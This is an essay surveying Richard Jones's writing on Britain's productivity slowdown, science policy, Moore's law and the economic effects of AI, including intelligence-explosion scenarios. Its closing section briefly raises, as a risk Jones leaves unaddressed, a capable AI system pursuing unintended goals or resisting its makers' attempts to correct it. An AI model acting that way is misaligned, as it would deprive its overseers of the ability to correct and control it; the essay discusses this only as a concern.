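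In *The UK's continuing economic growth crisis*, written in late 2025, Jones uses a simpler measure, output (GDP) per person. This grew by about 2.3 per cent a year from 1955 to 2008 and returned to its trend after every recession, but it did not return after 2008. It grew by 1.4 per cent a year between 2010 and 2019, before the pandemic. Jones calculates that output per person is now £16,500, or 29 per cent, below the old trend.

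Small differences in growth produce gaps of this size because they compound. Suppose that an economy used to grow by 2 per cent a year and then grows by 0.5 per cent for 16 years:

on trend: 1.02¹⁶ = 1.37
actual: 1.005¹⁶ = 1.08

The gap is 0.29 of the starting output. Actual output is therefore 21 per cent below trend, which is equivalent to the trend being 27 per cent above actual output. The percentages differ because the first is a share of the trend figure and the second is a share of the actual figure. Similarly, Jones's 29 per cent shortfall means that people would be about 41 per cent better off if the trend had continued.

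The size of the gap also depends on the trend. In *The UK's crisis of economic growth* (2023), Jones used a trend of 2.1 per cent and found a shortfall of 25 per cent. Raising the trend to 2.3 per cent by itself adds two or three percentage points to the shortfall. The Irish Times' *The roots of the British malaise lie in a sick economy* (2025) uses the faster growth of 1990 to 2007 as its trend and finds a shortfall of 33 per cent, the largest in the G7 plus Spain. Recent growth has been even weaker. According to the Resolution Foundation's *Mountain climbing updated* (2026), output per person rose by only 0.8 per cent in the six years after its pre-pandemic peak.

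When Jones wrote in 2023, real average weekly earnings had essentially not risen for more than a decade. He has since traced everything wrong with British politics and economics to productivity. That is too strong, but it is hard to see how wages could have kept rising at the old rate without productivity growth.

He is also scathing about official forecasts. In *Ten years of banging on about productivity*, he shows that the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose forecasts limit spending under the government's own fiscal rules, kept predicting a recovery in productivity growth until 2017. Martin's review of the research partly excuses these predictions. Firms usually keep spare workers in a recession, so productivity falls and then recovers, and most observers expected the same pattern again. That explains the 2011 forecasts better than the 2016 ones, because business surveys had shown since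 about 2013–14 that firms no longer had much spare capacity.

### What caused it?

Jones argues that Brexit may have worsened the productivity slowdown but cannot have started it, because the slowdown was visible in 2008 and the referendum was in 2016. He also expects long lags between cause and effect, as when a householder neglects the roof and feels richer until it leaks. When he fitted two growth curves to the productivity figures, the best fit put the break in 2005, and he came to suspect that the financial crisis was more a symptom of the slowdown than its cause.

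Martin reaches a similar date from data on individual industries. Productivity in the median industry grew by just 0.1 per cent in 2007, down from nearly 2 per cent in earlier years. A surge in finance and insurance hid this in the national total. He puts the trend for the whole economy at about 2 per cent a year before the slowdown and 0.4 to 0.5 per cent after it.

Jones suspects several causes from before the crisis. Research spending fell steeply relative to the economy in the 1990s as the government withdrew from applied research, while privatised industries and struggling conglomerates such as ICI and GEC cut their laboratories. Shareholders wanted quick returns. North Sea oil pushed up the pound, which hurt exporters (Dutch disease), and a financial bubble then distorted the economy further. He thinks cuts to public investment after 2008 made things worse.

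His rule about timing is sound, but it eliminates suspects without convicting any. If lags can be of any length, almost every policy of the 1980s and 1990s remains a candidate. An earlier break also creates a difficulty for British explanations, because productivity growth in the United States slowed at about the same time. Fernald and Inklaar, in *The UK Productivity "Puzzle" in an International Comparative Perspective*, argue that the United States and northern Europe had very similar slowdowns. Two Bank of England economists, Piton and Cadamagnani (2026), in *Is UK productivity growth low?*, compare annual growth in output per hour, leaving out most public services:

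| | 1998–2007 | 2008–19 | Fall (points) | 2020–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2.5% | 0.3% | 2.2 | 0.7% |
| United States | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.4 | 2.2% |
| France | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.7 | −0.3% |
| Germany | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.2 | 0.5% |

More than half of Britain's fall is thus shared with other countries. Piton and Cadamagnani attribute this shared part to the end of the computer and internet boom and to diminishing gains from globalisation. They attribute the rest mainly to Britain's shrinking manufacturing sector and, later, to Brexit, which the Bank expects to leave potential productivity 3¼ per cent lower by the end of 2028. A planned correction to the hours-worked figures may also add 0.4 points a year to British growth in 2008–19, which would bring Britain's fall close to France's. Jones mostly compares Britain with its own past, so his graphs probably overstate how much of the fall needs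 a British explanation.

The evidence for the explanation Jones favours, a lack of research, is mixed. He cites work that found the largest slowdowns in transport equipment, pharmaceuticals, software and telecommunications, all of which depend heavily on research. But statisticians revised the industry figures in 2021, raising productivity growth in telecommunications considerably, and Martin warns that older findings may no longer hold. Newer studies point to manufacturing, information technology and finance. Economists also find the slowdown in manufacturing and technology puzzling because firms there kept spending heavily on research after the crisis. The official figures had also missed much of the research that small British firms do, and correcting them brings Britain's research spending closer to that of other rich countries. The correction raises the figures for every year, so there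 may still have been a decline in the 1990s, but the claim that Britain still does unusually little research is weaker.

Jones also blames low investment, which accounts for about a third of the slowdown in Martin's calculations, with TFP accounting for the rest. Some of the low investment may itself result from slow TFP growth, because firms have less reason to invest when technology improves slowly. Chadha and Samiri add in *Macroeconomic Perspectives on Productivity* that falling interest rates and a growing workforce should have encouraged investment. British investment outside manufacturing has been close to the G7 average.

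Some economists put more weight on the financial crisis itself. Banks that were lenient with weak borrowers kept unproductive firms alive, and cheap labour gave employers little reason to buy machines. This explanation fits the first few years well but the later ones poorly, because business investment was nearly back to trend by 2015 and productivity growth was not.

Energy costs are a more recent problem. High prices now threaten the remaining chemical and steel firms, but Jones points out that manufacturing's share of the economy fell fastest between 1995 and 2005, when energy was cheap and getting cheaper. Energy saving doesn't seem to explain the productivity slowdown either, because the slowdown stays at 1.7 points when Martin leaves out energy and water companies. Britain cut emissions faster than most countries, and saving energy looks like falling productivity because official statistics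 measure a power company's output by the energy it delivers.

Planning rules have many critics among the self-described Anglofuturists, a loose movement that wants Britain to build more houses, railways and power stations. The Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimates in *Government must ramp up not run-down its own growth strategy* that a package including planning and trade reform could add 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person. That would be a large gain, but the estimate does not show that planning caused the slowdown. Jones sympathises with the Anglofuturists' aims but thinks they have too few ideas beyond deregulation. He points out that between 1950 and 1980, when the state was large and research spending high, Britain built most of its motorways and built houses at a rate not matched since. Britain already had planning laws then, though the planning process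 was far quicker.

### Research, nuclear power and manufacturing

Jones calls the present government's growth plan "sensible stuff". It combines more public investment, tax relief for research, an industrial strategy and faster planning decisions. He fears it may be the last attempt at gradual change before something more radical and not necessarily better.

His own proposals begin with research inside companies. He has long criticised "supply side" innovation policy, which pays for university science and trains skilled people in the hope that firms will then innovate. Universities cannot collaborate with industrial laboratories that have closed. In one post, Jones used an EU survey of the 2,000 companies that spend the most on research to calculate that British-owned firms do 2.8 per cent of the world's business research, and only 0.6 per cent of the research in software. Foreign-owned companies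 do about half of the business research in Britain, and they could move it elsewhere. He wants the state to pay for directed research on products it will need anyway, such as medicines and cheap low-carbon energy.

He also wants research spread more evenly across Britain, where large cities outside London have below-average productivity. In *The Missing 4 Billion*, a report for the innovation foundation Nesta, he and Tom Forth set out how research could work for the whole country. His criticism of supply-side policy applies here too, since a new laboratory in a poorer region will do little for local productivity unless nearby firms can use its results.

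Nuclear power is Jones's main example of what a country loses when it stops making things. In *Ownership, Control, National capability*, he recalls visiting Hitachi in Tokyo in 2013 to offer British help with two reactors it planned to build in Wales. Hitachi politely refused because it owned the technology, it already had suppliers, and the British government wasn't paying. It withdrew from the project in 2020. In 2014 the government planned 18 gigawatts of new nuclear power, but by late 2025 only 3.2 gigawatts were under construction.

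Many people blame regulation. The policy analyst Sam Dumitriu told a House of Commons committee that a nuclear plant costs about six times as much per kilowatt in Britain as in South Korea. *Why British nuclear flopped* contrasts the 50-page report of a 1958 planning inquiry with an environmental assessment of more than 44,000 pages for Hinkley Point C, which the French state company EDF is building in Somerset.

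Jones agrees that regulation adds cost, including £700 million to protect fish at Hinkley. But the estimate for the whole station, at 2015 prices, rose from £18 billion in 2016 to between £31 billion and £34 billion in 2024, while the regulatory extras he could identify came to hundreds of millions each. Those extras leave out the cost of delay, so his comparison understates the burden of regulation. His better evidence comes from France, where the cost of EDF's reactor at Flamanville rose from €4.3 billion to €13.2 billion under French rules. France's Court of Auditors put much of the blame on skills lost during a gap of about fifteen years in reactor building. South Korea's low costs do not settle whether regulation or lost skills matters more, because it has kept building reactors and so kept its skills.

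Jones uses "national capability" to mean people who know how to do something, organisations that let them do it, and networks that bring them together. He thinks Britain can rebuild it only by building projects and owning enough of each one to decide who learns from it. Policy Exchange's *The Nuclear State* similarly warns that political will alone does not produce capability.

Manufacturing now makes up about 8 per cent of the British economy, roughly half its share in 1990. In *Good reasons and bad reasons for supporting manufacturing*, Jones argues that it matters because its productivity tends to grow quickly. Since 1995 its total factor productivity has grown faster than that of any other British sector except information and communication. He dismisses nostalgia for factory jobs, observing that any country would want a machine that could make anything from a software blueprint, as Drexler's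 followers hoped, even though it would employ nobody.

But some of that growth is hard to repeat. Martin cites evidence that much of the improvement before 2008 came from low-productivity factories shedding workers as the sector shrank. The United States also fits the argument poorly. Manufacturing is only 10 per cent of its economy, yet it has the fastest productivity growth in the table above, helped by its technology companies. These objections apply less to Jones's security argument. The pandemic interrupted supplies of chips and drugs, and the war in Ukraine showed how much depends on being able to make drones and shells quickly. Jones wants Britain to find the weak points in its supply chains and deal with them alongside its allies. He does not want self-sufficiency, which is impossible for a country with less than 3 per cent of the world's high-tech economy.

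### Science policy since 2025

In November 2025 Jones told a Royal Society panel that twenty years of agreement about British science policy would probably soon end. The published version, *UK Science in a post-liberal world*, became his most popular post of the year. Governments of both main parties had protected university science and increased its budgets. But Labour and the Conservatives together were polling at about 35 per cent, while the right-wing Reform party had 30 per cent and the Greens 13. Reform and Green supporters trust science less. Jones also pointed to energy shortages, war in Europe, hostility to universities, the uncertain effects of AI and the failing economy. He expected growing demands to "re-build, re-energise, re-arm and re-industrialise", and warned that they could lead to good or bad policies. He meant to be provocative, and said that other panel members were more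 optimistic.

Changes were already under way at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, formed by merging seven research councils and other bodies. Rathbone (2026), in *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?*, reports that £38.6 billion over four years will go into three "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government priorities and support for innovative companies. Previously each council chose its own balance between them. In *UK science policy in transition* (2026), Jones calls this the biggest upheaval since the 1980s. Curiosity-driven work gets 38 per cent of the budget, but much of that goes to universities as block grants. Only a little over £800 million a year is left for proposals that scientists submit to the councils in their own disciplines.

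Jones thinks some change of this kind is unavoidable, and it is close to the directed research he has asked for since 2014. He described it to Times Higher Education as a "much more hands-on, state-led approach". Yet firms still choose how to spend the largest single subsidy, tax credits for business research, which cost about £7.6 billion in 2023–24. Universities lose about £5 billion a year on research. They used to cover the gap with fees from overseas students, but those fees now also have to cover losses on teaching British students.

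A later 2026 post, *Winds of change for UK science policy*, responds to a Conservative plan to cut UKRI's budget by 20 per cent, or £6 billion over three years, and spend the money on military drones. Jones sees this as evidence that the old agreement is breaking down, and notes that a Conservative government created UKRI. He advises scientists to show that research can raise living standards, improve public services and make the country safer, and to change how they work if it does not.

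## Moore's law, the intelligence explosion and the economic effects of AI

Computing was the one field where Jones agreed that progress had been exponential. In his 2025 post *Moore's Law, past and future*, he argues that progress has slowed there too.

Jones separates three senses of "Moore's law". Strictly, it is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use it for the growth of computing power and the fall in its cost, and more loosely for the idea that technology in general is accelerating. Predictions of a Singularity rely on this third sense. Jones thinks the strict version no longer holds and the second is arguable. He rejects the third because some technologies accelerate while others stagnate or even regress.

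Jones's evidence on the strict version of Moore's law is the smallest area that one transistor can occupy. Density doubled every 2.2 years until 2002 and a little more slowly until 2009. Engineers then redesigned the transistor to stand up from the silicon like a fin, which kept the trend going for about another decade. The trend had clearly levelled off by the "2 nm" generation, a marketing label that no longer matches the actual dimensions, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced in 2025. The industry's own roadmap projects that manufacturers will stack transistors in pairs around 2031 and after that add more layers without further shrinking.

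Speed stopped improving much earlier. Until about 2004 a smaller transistor was also a faster one, a relation that engineers call Dennard scaling. Jones says that heat ended it, and a standard formula, which is not in his post, shows how. A transistor gives off heat at a rate of roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches each second. Suppose engineers halve every dimension, halve the voltage and double the speed. Each transistor then gives off a quarter of the heat, and four times as many fit into the same area, so the chip runs no hotter. But at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. If it stays fixed, the same change quadruples the heat from each square millimetre. Manufacturers instead put several processors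 on each chip, which helps only if programmers can divide up the work.

Jones puts growth in computing power at 50 per cent a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. For the slowdown, an older Soft Machines post, *Technological innovation in the linear age*, gives figures from a textbook by John Hennessy and David Patterson: 23 per cent a year from 2003 to 2011, and only 3.5 per cent from 2015. Over twenty years, the fastest and slowest of these rates give

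1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300
1.035²⁰ ≈ 2

The slow rate applies to general-purpose microprocessors, however, and AI mostly runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips specialised for multiplying large tables of numbers. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* estimates that operations per dollar on AI chips double about every two years, as fast as in the period Jones remembers as extraordinary. He knows that these chips have improved quickly, but he points out that only a fraction of the gains in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, came from smaller transistors, and he wonders whether the other sources of improvement will run out.

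Jones's dates are also open to dispute. He writes that the fall in computing costs began to slow in the mid-2000s, and cites Coyle and Hampton (2023) for context. But they found that costs kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s. If they are right, the slower fall in costs came too late to explain a productivity slowdown that began around 2005. Jones himself had doubted that explanation.

He is more persuasive about the cost of progress. In another older post he calculated that the research spending needed to double processing power rose by about 18 per cent a year, and so doubled roughly every four years. He thought companies were close to giving up, which was premature, since the industry has brought out several more generations of chips. He also calls the growth that comes from buying more chips "fundamentally linear", because the second thousand cost as much as the first, but the number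 of chips can still grow exponentially for as long as spending does.

The larger objection is that AI improves through better algorithms as well as better hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's performance with about a sixth of the computing. Four years at that rate would give a 1,300-fold gain, which took chips about seventeen years at their fastest. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Transistor density is therefore a poor guide to the future of AI. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so expensive chips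 could still slow the search for better algorithms.

### The new Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Soft Machines' *Productivity and artificial intelligence*, written around the end of 2023, describes a "new Solow paradox", in which a decade of rapid progress in machine learning had produced no detectable rise in productivity growth.

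Jones gives two possible explanations. Pessimists such as the economist Robert Gordon think today's inventions, AI included, matter less than electricity or antibiotics did. Optimists think the gains will come late, as they did with electricity. Factories built around a central steam engine had to be rearranged before electric motors were much use, and output per worker may have dipped in the meantime.

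Jones's own argument concerns rate-limiting steps, the slowest parts of a process, which set the pace of the whole. His example is drug discovery. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the folded shape of a protein from the sequence of its parts, a problem theorists had failed to solve for decades. It succeeded because the problem was well defined and scientists had spent decades collecting protein structures for it to learn from. Investors hoped AI would have similar success in finding new medicines. BenevolentAI, a British company, went public in 2021 at a valuation of €1.5 billion. After one of its drugs failed in a mid-stage trial, it laid off 180 people, and its value fell to €90 million.

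According to the pharmaceutical analyst Jack Scannell, whom Jones cites, finding candidate molecules was never the main obstacle. Drug companies lack laboratory tests and disease models that reliably predict what will work in patients. A simple formula, added here, shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share s of the work m times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

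If the search for candidates takes a tenth of the total time and AI makes it a hundred times faster, the whole process speeds up by only 11 per cent. If AI could make nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster, the process would go about nine times faster.

One company's failed drug is weak evidence, since most drugs fail in trials whoever designs them. The formula also leaves out any effect a faster step might have on the slower ones. Better drug candidates might fail less often, and AI might improve the disease models too. But Scannell's point doesn't depend on BenevolentAI, and Jones reasonably concludes from it that language models will raise productivity most where reading and writing are the bottleneck.

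Economists have made related arguments with formal models. Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. Charles I. Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to whole sectors of the American economy. They estimate that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity combined. Automation therefore contributes to growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The remaining tasks are "weak links" that hold back growth. Their numbers are still very preliminary.

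Richard Jones reaches a similar conclusion by looking at particular industries, and he adds that some links stay weak because progress in materials and biology is slow. In the formula above, though, the limit disappears as s approaches 1. Weak links can delay explosive growth for a long time, but they rule it out only if some essential tasks can never be automated.

### Three scenarios

In May 2025 Jones returned to the subject in *The economic impact of AI*. He was "deeply uncertain" about what would happen, and described three scenarios chiefly to show what different people were assuming.

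The first is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so its capability rises very quickly. Jones thought it fair to assume AI was already helping to optimise its own algorithms. To transform the economy, it would also have to act on the physical world, through robots and automated laboratories. The laboratories would then invent better computing hardware, speeding up the loop. Whoever achieved this first would gain unprecedented economic and political power. Jones called this a fairly conservative version of what Silicon Valley believes.

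In a 2024 post on AI in polymer science, Jones wrote that a "self-driving lab", in which software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out, was not an unrealistic hope. But he thought a lab that could handle many kinds of chemistry was still a long way off. He also thought existing scientific papers would not supply enough data, so people or machines would still have to make and test the materials.

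Jones calls his second scenario "Excel in prose". In it, language models automate routine verbal work much as spreadsheets automated bookkeeping, and businesses slowly reorganise around them. Productivity growth might double, returning to the rates of the 1990s, but medicine and energy would continue to advance slowly. He thinks most economists and policymakers outside the AI business expect something like this.

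In the third scenario, "crash and burn", models remain unreliable, and competition from cheap rivals, many of them open source, prevents the big companies from charging enough to recover their spending. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reported $246 billion of capital spending on AI in 2024, up from $151 billion the year before. When investors lose confidence, share prices collapse, some financial institutions fail and venture capital for other technologies becomes scarce. People eventually find uses for the data centres, as they did for the infrastructure built during the dot-com boom.

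These scenarios affect one another. Jones points out that anyone who believes in the first should logically devote "all possible resources" to getting there first. Spending on that scale would also make a crash very damaging, so belief in an intelligence explosion makes the third scenario more likely if the explosion doesn't arrive in time to pay for the spending. Jones does not draw this last conclusion himself, but it follows from his account. By the end of 2025 he noted in Soft Machines that talk of an AI bubble had become mainstream, and repeated that he didn't think anyone knew how things would turn out.

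### Robots that build factories

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, supports the physical half of the first scenario. In June 2025 he proposed that people build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. The robots would then mine, drive trucks and run factories, producing more robots, chip plants and data centres.

Soft Machines' *AI and the manufacturing firm of the future* calls the idea of automating factories with humanoid robots "profoundly unimaginative". Nobody automates a chemical works by having a humanoid robot open valves and stir tanks. In the most advanced factories, which make the chips that AI runs on, silicon wafers go through hundreds of steps without a human touching them, carried by wheeled robots. Jones expects AI to be useful for tuning each machine and simulating whole production lines.

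Jones's main example is TSMC, which is highly automated yet employs 84,000 people, more than 80 per cent of them graduates. It spends over $23 billion a year on plant and equipment and $6 billion on research. Much of what its engineers know is in their heads or protected as trade secrets, so no language model could have learned it from the internet. Jones accepts that automation makes machinery cheaper and so encourages more automation, but says this is an old process that owes little to language models.

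Like Jones, *Toward deep automation*, a post in his old opponent Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, rejects humanoid robots as the model for advanced manufacturing. Jones's own post on polymer science contains a better case for them. The Liverpool chemist Andy Cooper fits standard industrial robots into laboratories designed for people, because mass-produced robots get cheaper faster than custom-built equipment. The same reasoning could apply to humanoids in the many workplaces that are far less automated than a chip plant.

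Altman's argument requires machines that can make more machines with little human help, but they don't need legs. Forethought expects such a loop to start later and run more slowly than an intelligence explosion, since robots take time to build and robotics improves more slowly than AI. TSMC's reliance on graduates is a real obstacle to this loop. But a capable enough AI could do some of the graduates' work, and companies could train it on their own records. Jones expects manufacturers to feed their process data to AI. It is still unclear how much of the remaining know-how can be captured that way.

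### The scenarios at the end of 2026

AI research has come closer to the first scenario than Jones's cautious tone suggested. METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to complete it half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

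OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. This unevenness is to be expected if the rate-limiting argument is right. Even if 46 per cent of all research work took no time, research would go less than twice as fast. Still, the success rate doubled in seven months, and if that continues, the bottlenecks inside AI research may not last long.

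Progress in mathematics has been more dramatic. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day, Retraction Watch reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Mathematics suits AI because the problems are precise and a computer can check many of the proofs, so these results don't show that drug trials will speed up. But they rule out part of the third scenario, in which language models turn out to be automated "catechisms of cliché" and the technology disappoints.

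The productivity figures fit the second scenario best. In the Bank of England comparison in the previous section, American productivity grew faster in 2020–25 than in 2008–19, though more slowly than before the financial crisis, while British growth remained weak. In May 2025, Jones attributed some of the American upturn to oil, gas and the technology industry itself. But productivity had also risen in service industries that merely use technology, and he thought it plausible that AI was responsible for part of that. AI can't explain all of the improvement, because the 2020–25 period begins nearly three years before ChatGPT was released. An intelligence explosion in its early stages could produce similar figures, because it would begin in software and reach the rest of the economy later.

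Financial news is harder to interpret. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, which is compatible with all three scenarios. Nvidia's revenue is largely what other companies spend on AI, and it would look much the same in the last months of a bubble as at the start of a lasting boom. It would be more useful to know how much those companies' customers pay for AI, compared with what it costs to provide.

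Shares in AI companies have fallen even as those sales rose. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

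These falls are some evidence for "crash and burn", but they are small compared with the dot-com crash, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. They also fit "Excel in prose", in which Jones expects many of the early companies to go bankrupt while the technology spreads. Even an intelligence explosion could ruin investors who backed the wrong company. "Crash and burn" predicts both that the technology will disappoint and that its owners will lose their money. By late 2026 the prediction about the technology looks wrong, though the owners could still lose their money.

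### Superintelligence and control

Jones has written less about machines that might surpass people in general. In *Productivity and artificial intelligence* he placed the subject "at the intersection of technology, biology and eschatology" and chose not to discuss it there.

Jones returned to the subject in a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, which criticises Silicon Valley's hopes for superintelligence and space settlement. He found the book convincing. In his summary, some of the world's richest men hold beliefs that are "frankly unhinged" and are committing enormous resources based on them. He recalled a Foresight Institute weekend in San Francisco in 2005, where he met dot-com millionaires and the occasional congressman among the enthusiasts. Twenty years later, he wrote, people with the same outlook control hundreds of billions of dollars and include a vice-president.

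David Wood, the transhumanist who had answered Jones's earlier post on determinism, reviewed the same book on dw2blog. He gave "three cheers" to its criticism of the movement's moral certainty, but argued that Becker dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI by attacking weak versions of the concern. This complaint applies to Jones only as far as he relies on the book for that point. But a belief's influence, or the wealth of the people who hold it, is not evidence about whether engineers could control a machine more capable than themselves.

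Jones's posts on the economics of AI do not address the arguments for AI risk, including the possibility that a very capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended or resist their attempts to correct it. In his first scenario, the danger is that a few people will control the technology and gain too much power. He assumes they will be able to control it.
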